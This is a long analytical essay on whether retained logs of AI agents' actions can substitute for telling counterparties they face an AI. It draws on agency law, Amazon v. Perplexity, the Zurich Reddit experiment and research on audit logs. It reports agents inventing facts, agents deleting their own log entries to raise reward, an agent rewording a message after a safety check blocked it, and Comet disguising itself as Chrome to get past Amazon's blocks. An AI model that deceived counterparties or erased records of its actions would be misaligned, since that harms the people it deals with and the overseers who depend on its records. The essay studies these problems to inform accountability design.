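# Can retained logs replace disclosure when AI agents act for people?

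## Agents, disclosure and logs: the claim to be tested

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal its user has set, by taking actions such as sending messages, buying things or changing files. The model is usually a large language model like those that power chatbots. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by what happens after the user makes a request. A chatbot asked for a travel itinerary returns text and waits, while an agent given the same task can work through booking sites, check prices against the user's stored preferences, and pay with the user's saved card. The agent works in a loop, taking a step, reading the result and choosing the next step, and the user may see none of this until the end.

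People now use agents to write, buy, book and negotiate, often without telling the other side that it is dealing with a machine, or whose machine it is. One proposal would allow this as long as someone keeps a full record of what the agent did and can produce it later.

Only some of the products that their makers call agents would raise the issue. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, included a product only if it met four criteria. It had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through several steps (in practice, at least three tool calls without help), change things outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. Twelve of the 30 were chat applications with tools, five worked through a browser, and thirteen were for automating workflows inside businesses.

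Buying through AI agents is still rare. The payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*), compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier. Lack of trust is probably part of the reason. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

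AI agents can already negotiate deals for people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 of the company's employees told an AI interviewer what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then haggled for them in an office marketplace for a week and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The agents never went back to the employees for approval, an arrangement that Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment.

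### Who stands where

The user is the person or firm the agent acts for. The operator, called the "deployer" in EU law, is whoever runs the agent and controls its settings. The provider is the company that builds the agent or its model and offers it to others. The counterparty is the person, firm or website the agent deals with.

One person can hold two of these roles. Someone who installs an open-source agent on her own laptop is both user and operator. Several companies can also share one role. HubSpot's Breeze, which Staufer and colleagues examine closely, runs on OpenAI's models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the business customer configures the agent. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will make of the agent, and they have no way to inspect how the model behaves. When companies share a role like this, none of them can be sure of seeing everything the agent did, which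 complicates any duty to record it.

The law has dealt for centuries with similar problems raised by human agents such as brokers. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, observe that computer scientists usually consider two parties, the agent and the person who sets its goal. Agency law covers three: the principal (here, the user), the agent and the third party (here, the counterparty). A seller who deals with a broker wants to know whether the buyer behind the broker can pay and will perform. If an authorised broker names that buyer, the contract binds the buyer and seller, and the broker is not a party to it. If the broker does not reveal that they are acting for someone else, the seller can sue the broker personally, which gives human agents a strong reason to disclose.

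An AI agent has no such reason to disclose. Software is not a legal entity and cannot be liable, as Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains. It can still form contracts for its user under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads section 14 of that act as covering deals between two agents that no human reviews. So the deal probably binds the user, but the agent has no money or reputation to lose by staying silent. Any pressure to disclose has to fall on the user, the operator or the provider.

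### Two kinds of disclosure, and the log

AI disclosure means telling the counterparty, at or before the contact, that it is dealing with an AI system. Identity disclosure means telling the counterparty whose agent it is, or who operates it. An email that an agent writes and sends from its user's address, under the user's name, discloses identity but not that an AI wrote it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) uses agent-written email to show that the duty in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system, extends beyond the agent's user to the recipient. An agent can also disclose that it is an AI without disclosing whose agent it is. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) calls for agents to identify themselves to the platforms they visit, but would let them show by default only that some person has authorised them, without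 naming that person.

The timing of disclosure can also vary. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that a model state plainly that it is an AI whenever someone asks. This protects people who already suspect they are dealing with an AI, but not a counterparty who has no suspicion and so will not ask.

Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure to users or third parties for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests cryptographically so that websites could verify where they came from. These counts come from public documents and correspondence with developers, not from tests of the agents' behaviour, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their developers have documented.

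A log is a record of events made automatically as they happen. A retention duty is a legal duty to keep certain records for a set time and produce them on demand. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for verifiable agent records, says that people who have delegated work to an agent need to know what happened, prove it to third parties, and check that the agent stayed within its authority. These needs all arise after the event, but the counterparty learns nothing from a log during the contact with the agent.

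| | Who learns | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | The counterparty | That it is dealing with an AI system | At or before the contact |
| Identity disclosure | The counterparty | Whose agent it is, or who operates it | At or before the contact |
| Log under a retention duty | Whoever can demand the log, such as a court or regulator | What the agent did and for whom | Afterwards, if someone asks |

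The table relies on a distinction between transparency and accountability. Transparency means that someone can see what is going on, and accountability means that someone has to answer for it. A message that opens with "I am an AI assistant" and names nobody gives the counterparty transparency but almost no accountability. A sealed log that ties every message to a named user provides accountability but gives the counterparty almost no transparency. Identity disclosure provides both, because the counterparty can consider who the user is before a deal and pursue them afterwards if necessary. The proposal to accept logs in place of disclosure would therefore give up transparency towards the counterparty in exchange for accountability.

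### Ana, Ben and the car

Suppose Ana wants to sell her car and hands the job to an AI agent. The agent advertises the car and exchanges forty messages with Ben, a buyer. It never mentions that it is a machine, and in one message it falsely writes that the car "has never been in an accident". Ben buys the car and later learns about the accident from a garage.

The case goes only slightly beyond current practice. In May 2026, Dealership Guy's *First publicly known agent-to-agent car deal goes down in Salt Lake City* (2026) reported a sale with AI agents on both sides.

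The forty messages alone do not show who is to blame. Ana may have told the agent to hide the accident. She may have said nothing about the car's history, leaving the agent to fill the gap with what sellers usually write. Or she may have told the agent about the accident, and it may have written the opposite. Ben sees the same sentence in each case, though Ana's fault ranges from fraud to trusting a faulty product. A record that included her instructions could show which of these happened.

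An agent could realistically make things up. In Anthropic's marketplace, one agent that was arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for a slow reply and falsely blamed a move to a new home. The company suspects that the model had slipped into the role of a human chatting online. Nobody lost money, but in a car sale a similar invention could mislead the buyer about the fact they most need to know. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, lists similar risks, including that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them and that long chains of automated steps are hard to trace afterwards.

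### Why anyone would prefer a log

Disclosure may expose the user, lead the counterparty to refuse or block the agent, or achieve nothing because the counterparty ignores it. Exposure is a worry for ordinary buyers. Fortune's *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025) describes an agent, sold by the US company CarEdge, that haggles with car dealers from alias contact details so that they never get the customer's real phone number or email address during the negotiation. Blocking is common enough to matter. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers disagree about how far to admit shopping agents, and that Amazon shuts out those of other companies. However, a US appeals court has so far left Perplexity's agent free to shop there. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that disclosure works only for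 people who have alternatives and the time, attention and skill to evaluate what is disclosed. They are discussing conflicts of interest that an agent's maker should reveal to its user, but a buyer who skims forty messages is in much the same position.

Being labelled as AI also lowered players' earnings in a bargaining experiment. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports on 2,234 people who played a game in which three players divide 12 points and any two can close a deal. The screen labelled each opponent as Human or AI, but humans made every decision. In groups with both labels, the average player labelled AI took home roughly 18% less in each round than the average player labelled Human. Players with the AI label joined slightly fewer agreements (83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2%), but most of the gap came from worse terms in the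 deals they joined. When a player presented as human faced one opponent of each kind, the average opening offer was 3.3 points to the opponent labelled Human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI.

Telling players that the AI was acting for a person made little difference. The gap was £0.160 per round for an "autonomous" AI and £0.148 for a "delegate", though the results are compatible with a modest effect of the description in either direction. On this evidence, Ana could not count on avoiding the penalty by saying that her agent acts for a real person. The game was artificial and the sample came from one US online panel, so the 18% should not be applied to car sales. The direction of the disclosure effect still gives a user a sound reason to keep quiet about the AI.

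The same result can also support disclosure. The discount in the game was unfair because the same kind of player was behind both labels. Ben's situation is different. If agents invent facts more readily than private sellers do, or in ways that are harder to spot, it is sensible for him to offer less or demand an inspection when he sees the label. By hiding her use of an agent, Ana may keep him from taking those precautions.

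### The substitution claim

The substitution claim is that a mandatory retained log makes real-time disclosure unnecessary. For it to hold, seven premises have to be true.

1. Whatever disclosure does for the counterparty, a remedy afterwards can do as well. Ben loses nothing by learning about the machine, and about Ana, only once something has gone wrong.
2. The log contains what matters. This requires completeness, meaning that every event that should be in the log is there, and attribution, which ties each action to the person or firm responsible for it. A receipt for the sale would not be enough; Ana's instructions have to be there too.
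3. Later changes to the log would show. Integrity is the property that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since they were made. A tamper-evident log does not prevent such changes, but it allows a checker to detect them.
4. A court or regulator could rely on the log. Part of what persuades a court is the chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it.
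5. Firms under a retention duty do keep the records, including records that would embarrass them.
6. The privacy cost is acceptable. A log full enough to settle Ben's complaint also holds much that Ana and Ben wrote for other purposes, and the duty would cover every honest sale as well.
7. The duty reaches the agents that matter, and someone will ask for the log. If Ana's agent runs on her own laptop, a duty on companies may miss it. And if Ben never suspects a machine, he may not know that there is a log to request.

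Ben gets his remedy only if premises 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 all hold: the log must have been complete, survived unaltered, persuade a court, still exist and come to light. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together about 59% of the time. These numbers are invented, and in practice failures would tend to occur together, since a firm that loses records has probably also kept them badly. Still, a series of fairly reliable steps can add up to an unreliable remedy. Better engineering and stricter enforcement could make every step more reliable, but a more complete log is also more intrusive (premise 6).

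Premise 1 raises a different question, which is whether disclosure gives Ben something that no later remedy can replace, such as the chance to walk away or to pay for an inspection first. If it does, even a flawless log leaves him worse off. Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that logs should be compared with disclosure as it happens in practice, in a line of small print that Ben may never read. That lowers the standard a log has to meet. The claim might also hold for only one kind of disclosure. A log might replace identity disclosure, which Ben needs mostly when he has a complaint, but not AI disclosure, which he needs while he is deciding whether to believe what he reads.

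## What disclosure does at the moment of contact

If Ana's agent had opened its first message with "I am an AI assistant acting for Ana", Ben could have refused to deal with it, bargained harder, checked what it told him, kept private matters to himself, or noted whom to complain to. According to Premise 1, a remedy afterwards can do as much for him as each of these options would have, which is nearly true of some and false of others.

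### What a later record can restore

A log is most useful for handling complaints. If Ben knew the seller only by an alias, he can get Ana's name from a record that ties the messages to her. By then he may have lost time, and Ana may have spent the money, but he had little use for her name until something went wrong.

A log can also help a buyer recover losses from a false statement, but only if he pursues them. Suppose Ben paid $12,000, a fair price for the car as described, and the accident makes it worth $9,000 (the figures are invented). US sales law generally measures his loss as the difference, $3,000, and a log that preserves the false sentence makes it easy to prove what the agent wrote. But to recover the $3,000, Ben has to discover the accident, learn that a log exists, obtain it and perhaps sue, whereas an inspection before the sale might have cost him $150. If the loss were $200,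 he would probably give up, and even a perfect log wouldn't help him.

The price is a harder case. Ben might have opened at $10,500 if he had known he was haggling with software. The log records both sides' offers, but nobody can work out from them what Ben would have offered if he had known. It is similarly hard to establish whether he would have refused to deal at all. A court can unwind the sale, returning the car to Ana and the money to Ben, but only if it has a legal ground and Ben convinces it that he would have walked away. Some dealings cannot be unwound, such as a month of correspondence with someone who turns out not to exist.

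The clearest loss is private information. Ben might mention that his old car has died and that he starts a new job on Monday. People say such things to be friendly, but an agent can use them to refuse to lower its price. Ben cannot take the information back, and the log now holds another copy.

Defenders of the substitution claim can reasonably answer some of this by pointing out that sellers routinely withhold facts that would affect the price, such as how badly they need the money or whether anyone else has made an offer. If Ana's use of a machine is that kind of fact, Ben has lost an advantage he had no right to, and nobody has to restore it. Agency law treats an even more important fact, the identity of the other party to the deal, in the same way.

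### The undisclosed principal

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (American Law Institute, 2006) is a summary of US case law that courts often follow. Section 6.03 covers an agent who has authority to make a contract for someone else but lets the third party believe that the agent is acting alone. The agent is a party to the contract, and so is the hidden principal unless the contract excludes it. The principal and the third party then have broadly the same rights against each other as if the principal had made the contract in person.

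So a person may deal in secret and answer for it later, and this is the strongest precedent for the substitution claim. The practice can cost third parties money. In the mid-1960s, Walt Disney's company bought about 27,000 acres near Orlando through front companies, because landowners who knew the buyer would have asked for far more. No later remedy makes up that kind of loss. The law lets such bargains stand because it does not entitle a seller to a higher price from a richer buyer. The precedent therefore supports the claim on different grounds from premise 1. It shows that the law sometimes leaves the loss of an option uncompensated, not that a later remedy makes up for the loss.

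The parties can limit this rule by excluding undisclosed principals in their contract. Under section 6.11, the third party can also escape the contract if the agent falsely said it was acting for no one, and the agent or the principal had notice that the third party would not have dealt with the principal. Both conditions must hold, so the contract normally stands if the agent merely stayed silent, even if the seller would have refused to deal with the principal. English courts have disagreed in borderline cases. In *Said v Butt* (1920), a man who had quarrelled with a London theatre got a friend to buy him a first-night ticket. The court found that he had no contract with the theatre, which had a particular interest in choosing that night's audience. In *Dyster v Randall* (1926), a man who knew that the sellers distrusted him bought their land through someone else, and the court upheld the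 purchase.

In Ben's case, the rule would protect him if he asked whether he was writing to a person, the agent said yes, and Ana knew that he would not deal with a machine. A log would be excellent evidence of the lie. The rule would not protect Ben if he never asked.

There are reasons to doubt that the rule should carry over, however. A seller can pursue both the broker and the hidden buyer, but Ben can pursue only Ana, because the *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent. The principal may not be hidden from Ben either. If the agent signs its messages "Ana", he knows who is selling the car, but he is mistaken about how the messages were written. He may assume that the writer has driven the car, remembers its history and would be ashamed to be caught lying, and none of this is true of the software. A seller who doesn't know about the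 hidden buyer can still read the broker more or less correctly, but Ben's reading of every message is unreliable because he doesn't know that software wrote it.

### What people do when they are told

The best-known field experiment on disclosure, now old, is *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues, 2019). It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to get a sales call from a voice chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. The drop was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call.

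Businesses can fairly read this as evidence of prejudice against chatbots, since the chatbot was as good as an experienced salesperson. It also shows how much the timing of disclosure matters. Most of the customers who would have bought from an undisclosed chatbot did not buy when they were told at the outset. A customer who wasn't told could not have learned from a recording of the call what they would have chosen had they known.

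Later experiments show that a label affects some judgements much more than others. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments for various policies. Some readers saw a label saying that an AI wrote the text, some saw a label falsely crediting a human expert, and some saw no label. The messages shifted views by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds or how accurate they thought the message was.

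In the bargaining game of Godazgar and colleagues, by contrast, the AI label lowered players' earnings. The two results are compatible, because a reader can judge a policy argument on its merits, whoever wrote it, while a bargainer has to decide how to treat the other side. This suggests that AI disclosure would help Ben refuse and bargain, but perhaps not check what he is told. He might see the label, offer less, and still believe that the car had never been in an accident. This weakens the case for disclosure as an aid to checking, where a log is fairly strong.

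Disclosure also reduces trust in the user, and concealment may reduce it more if someone discovers it. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people judged managers, professors, analysts and others who had used AI in their work. People trusted those who disclosed it less than those who kept quiet, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI. A user who relies on a log instead of disclosure avoids these losses only if nobody opens the log, and so has a motive to keep others from opening it.

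Ben probably could not protect himself by working out from the text alone that he is dealing with a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI at the same time and then pick the human. They picked GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a persona, as the human 73% of the time. Models have improved a good deal since then.

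### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment that came close to testing the substitution claim, although they did not design it for that purpose. From late 2024 to early 2025, they used AI models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The researchers kept full records and told the moderators afterwards, in March 2025. The moderators told the members on 26 April in a post titled *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

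Some of the accounts had posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first used the posting history of the person being answered to guess their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

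The records did much of what a log is supposed to do. The moderators used them to identify the accounts, read the invented life stories and file a complaint with the university. The records also showed that the researchers' instructions to the model had falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

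No record could meet the moderators' main objection, which was that members come to the forum to talk to other people and had not agreed to be experimented on. Someone who had confided in a fellow survivor of rape learned months later that no such person existed. Members who had never met one of the accounts were also harmed, because they now had a reason to wonder whether everyone else was real. The moderators asked the university to block publication, partly because they feared it would encourage others to run similar experiments.

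The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that one of them had read every comment before it went up, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such systems are in real conditions. They apologised for breaking the rules but maintained that the importance of the topic justified it. Their argument is serious, because research ethics allows some deception if the researchers explain themselves afterwards, which is another precedent for replacing disclosure with a later account. But an independent body must normally approve the deception in advance and weigh the harm to people who cannot speak for themselves, and Ana's agent would have no such body. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules.

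### Amazon v. Perplexity

Unlike Ben and the forum's members, who did not know enough to object, Amazon objected in advance, repeatedly and in writing. In its dispute with Perplexity, the AI company that makes the Comet web browser, Amazon wants disclosure so that it can refuse.

Browsers send websites a user-agent string, a short line of text that identifies the browser. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user, and Perplexity declined to use the string to show when the Assistant was active. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that Amazon had said such a string would let it block the Assistant. According to Amazon's complaint, as quoted by PPC Land (2026), Comet instead sent the same string as Google's Chrome. Amazon argued that this made the agent look like a human customer, and that other browsers with agents identify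 those agents. In agency law terms, the two sides disagree about whether Comet only failed to disclose the agent or misrepresented it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' password-protected accounts and to destroy the data they had collected. She found strong evidence that Comet entered these accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that users' consent did not entitle a company to keep accessing a website that had told it to stop. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the order never took effect because the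 courts suspended it during the appeal.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the order on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They held that the Assistant is a tool, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon.

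The judges added that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute against liability, and that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals. They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, because its complaint that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price was abstract and its evidence of security risks was limited. In their view, keeping the Assistant out would leave shoppers with less choice and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

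None of this establishes a right to hide an agent. HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence, points out that the judges left the argument about the user-agent string unresolved because it no longer mattered once they had decided that Perplexity was not the one accessing Amazon. The judges also wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They did not rule on tort claims, and a footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the outcome might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or that contacts a website from its maker's own servers.

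Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022, hiQ won an important Ninth Circuit ruling on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a lower court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

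Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven of the court's judges. Its best argument, reported in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, was that a user may say only "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system then chooses Amazon, enters the stored password and clicks through to the purchase. On that account, the user never decided to visit Amazon. The court denied the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

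A log would be very useful in a dispute about paper towels, because the user's request and the agent's list of actions would show who chose the shop. But a log would not let Amazon turn the agent away on arrival, which is what Amazon sued for.

Amazon has since moved to contract law, filing an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It had also just blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the shops Muse could visit. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and that it appears to capture and store customers' passwords, although Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see them.

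Amazon has legitimate reasons for wanting to know when it is dealing with an agent. It holds customers' addresses and payment details, and it needs to stop security problems while they are happening. If a faulty agent leaks a thousand passwords, a log can help establish who should pay, but it can't undo the leak. Amazon also has reasons that its customers may not share. It earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, PPC Land reports, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest paper towels does not look at advertisements. Perplexity has accused Amazon of trying to stop users from avoiding advertisements, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

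Users also have an interest in choosing their own tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University that supported Perplexity's reading of the hacking laws, called the ruling a win for user control and for research into online platforms. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, saw a real conflict because websites need the power to exclude in order to fend off attacks, but will claim more of it than they should. He also asked what the ruling means for Perplexity's users, who may face Amazon's next claim if a court treats them as the ones accessing the site.

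As long as identifying an agent gets it shut out, users and their suppliers will have a strong motive to hide it. This supports limiting the grounds on which a dominant shop may refuse an agent at least as much as it supports letting agents go unannounced. A shop could have the right to know that a customer is using software without having the right to turn away every such customer.

Amazon could also find out for itself, though its employees spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet's agent. It put up a barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025, about six weeks after the browser's launch. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity got round the barrier within a day. Ben has no engineers, so unless the agent or Ana tells him what he is dealing with, he can judge only from the forty messages.

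## What the log must contain

Ben's forty messages include the false sentence about the accident, but they don't show where it came from. According to premise 2, the log would show this. That is true only if the log records every relevant event in enough detail.

### What there is to record, and who can record it

An agent's run starts with the user's instructions and the operator's standing instructions to the model. The model then makes tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as "send this message" or "fetch this page". Each call has arguments, such as a message's recipient and text, and returns a result. The user may approve some steps, and the agent may retry failed ones, save notes for later sessions, or hand part of the task to another agent. The model's version also matters, because a newer one may behave differently. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups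 of agents do, places recorders at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation.

No single party is well placed to record all of this. If Ana's agent uses a hosted model, the model's provider can record its input and output but may not know whether a message reached Ben. The operator can record the tool calls and settings. The website that carries the advertisement can record what the agent posted there, and Ben has the messages he received. Someone has to piece these records together after a dispute, which is inconvenient, but one record can expose a gap in another.

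### Five conditions for an audit

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from what an auditor should be able to state at the end of an investigation: what the agent did, in what context, whether it broke a given rule, who was responsible, and how far to trust the record. Each part of that verdict depends on a condition:

- Action recoverability: the log covers the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them.
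- Lifecycle coverage: the log also covers the stages around those actions, such as retries, approvals and hand-offs. If a safety check blocked the agent's first draft to Ben and the agent reworded it, the final message alone would look innocent.
- Policy checkability: the log holds the details needed to decide whether the agent followed a stated rule.
- Responsibility attribution: an auditor can follow an action back through any other agents and tools to the person who set the task.
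- Evidence integrity: an auditor can tell whether anyone has altered the log.

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability with two numbers, coverage rate and fidelity, because a log can miss whole events or details within them. Suppose that reconstructing a message takes four details: the time, the tool, the recipient and the text. If an agent sends Ben forty messages and the log lists them all, but records only the time and the tool, its coverage rate is 40/40 = 1 and its fidelity is 2/4 = 0.5. The log shows that the agent sent forty messages, but not who received them or what they said.

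Missing details also limit which rules anyone can check. Checking the rule "Ana must approve every message before the agent sends it" requires the message, the approval, and the time of each. Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only if each required field survives in at least one entry bearing on the rule. If even one field is missing from all of those entries, the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". For example, if the log format has no field for approvals, logging more messages does not make Ana's rule decidable.

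They admit that this result is not deep, since it follows directly from the definition. But in practice it means that whoever designs the log's format determines which complaints the log can settle, long before anything goes wrong.

The format must also tie each approval to what the person approved. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a press address after someone clicks to confirm in the chat window, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no approval for that recipient and document. Similarly, an entry that reads "user approved" would not show whether Ana had seen the sentence about the accident.

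All of this applies to rules that software can check mechanically. Ben's complaint is closer to a rule like "The agent must not mislead a buyer", which software can't check that way. A person would have to judge it from whatever fields the log contains.

### Tracing the false sentence

There are at least five ways the sentence could have got into the message, and each would leave different traces.

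| What happened | What the log must hold to show it |
|---|---|
| Ana told the agent to hide the accident | Her instruction, word for word |
| Ana told the agent that the car had never been in an accident | Her instruction, word for word |
| Ana mentioned the accident and the agent wrote the opposite | Her instruction and the message as sent |
| A web page supplied the claim | The text of the page as the agent received it, before it wrote the message |
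| The agent invented the claim | Everything the model received before it wrote the message, with no source for the claim anywhere in it |

One or two entries are enough to establish any of these except invention, which requires a complete record of the model's input. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in groups of agents, gives a matching rule for reading evidence, which is that a log cannot show that something was missing from an agent's input if nobody logged that input.

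Gaps in the log would therefore tend to help Ana. If she told the agent to hide the accident and the log lacks that instruction, her fraud looks like a malfunction of the agent. She might have given the instruction weeks before the conversation about the sale, and the agent could have saved it as a note, so the log should also include the agent's memory.

The log needs a copy of the web page, not just its address, because the page may have changed since. The model version and settings are also useful, because an expert could then give the same model the same inputs a hundred times and count how often it makes up a clean history. This would show a tendency but not what happened on the day, since a model's output varies from run to run.

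If Ana told the agent that the car had never been in an accident, even a perfect log could not show whether she knew that was false. Ben would need other evidence, such as a repair bill with her name on it.

### Events that nobody recorded

Engineers can link the entries in a log so that later changes show, but an event that was never recorded leaves no gap in the chain (*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, 2026). Some entries are lost to ordinary software faults. Agents have also deleted entries about their own actions, sometimes at a person's request and sometimes unprompted, when doing so raised their reward.

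*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests how such losses occur. Its system decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may go ahead, and saves the decision before announcing it. Across 70 runs and about 156,000 requests, with crashes, full disks and other faults, every decision the system announced was in the log. Shaw then let the database confirm entries before they had reached the disk. Crashes destroyed seven announced decisions across five runs, but the log still passed every integrity check.

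A smaller problem is that careful saving also records decisions the agent's software never used. The system logged 4,548 decisions that arrived too late to use and 287 for which the software got no answer. An entry permitting a message therefore does not prove that the agent sent it.

Zhao proves that no analysis of the log alone can make up for a missing entry, and the argument applies well to Ana's case. Suppose that in one history Ana never mentioned the accident to the agent, and in another she told the agent to hide it but the logging software dropped her instruction. The two logs are identical, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer for both. Unless that answer is "undecidable", it is wrong for one of them.

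The remedy is a second record that someone else writes. In Zhao's fictional firm, the agent's log passes its integrity checks and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server shows four. In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. Checking that the entries were still correctly linked caught none of them, while comparing the log with one kept outside that software caught all 28.

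Two other techniques help when no second record is complete. *HANSARD* would number the entries in each channel, so that a lost entry leaves a gap in the sequence. An event that bypassed the recorder would leave no gap, because it would never get a number. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) would compare the number of events in the log with the number that should be there. The expected number has to come from an independent source, such as the rules of the workflow, because a count taken from the log would also leave out the missing events.

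Several incomplete logs can also be used to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one log holds 80 actions, another holds 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log then contains 60% of the actions in the first. If its 60 actions are also 60% of the total, there were 100 actions. The two logs together hold 92, so about eight are missing from both. This assumes that the logs lose entries independently, which is doubtful when one crash can affect both. In tests reported in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, the range estimated from two ordinary system logs included the true figure in only 10 of 277 runs. The method also needed a record of the system's final state. Even with an accurate estimate, Ben would not know what the missing actions were.

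In Ana's case, there are independent records of what the agent did to Ben, but there may be none of what she told it to do. If the log holds 39 messages and Ben has 40, the log is clearly missing one. But Ben never receives Ana's instructions. If a provider hosts the model, its servers received them too, and its copy can be used to check hers. If the model runs on her laptop, she may have the only copy. Premise 2 is therefore fairly safe for the agent's messages but much weaker for the user's instructions, which matter most in deciding who is to blame.

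### How practical good logging is

Nian and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence, all produced with their own tools. They have not yet fully audited a working system.

Their evidence that current agents are badly prepared for audits is indirect, because it measures code security rather than logging. They scanned the source code of six open-source agent projects with a program that reported 617 security problems. Of these, 269 were critical, and most involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They argue that a project with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but an agent's security does not determine how good its logs are. Raw counts from such scanners can also mislead. A later version of the program reported 680 problems in OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and then classified 615 of them as probable false alarms.

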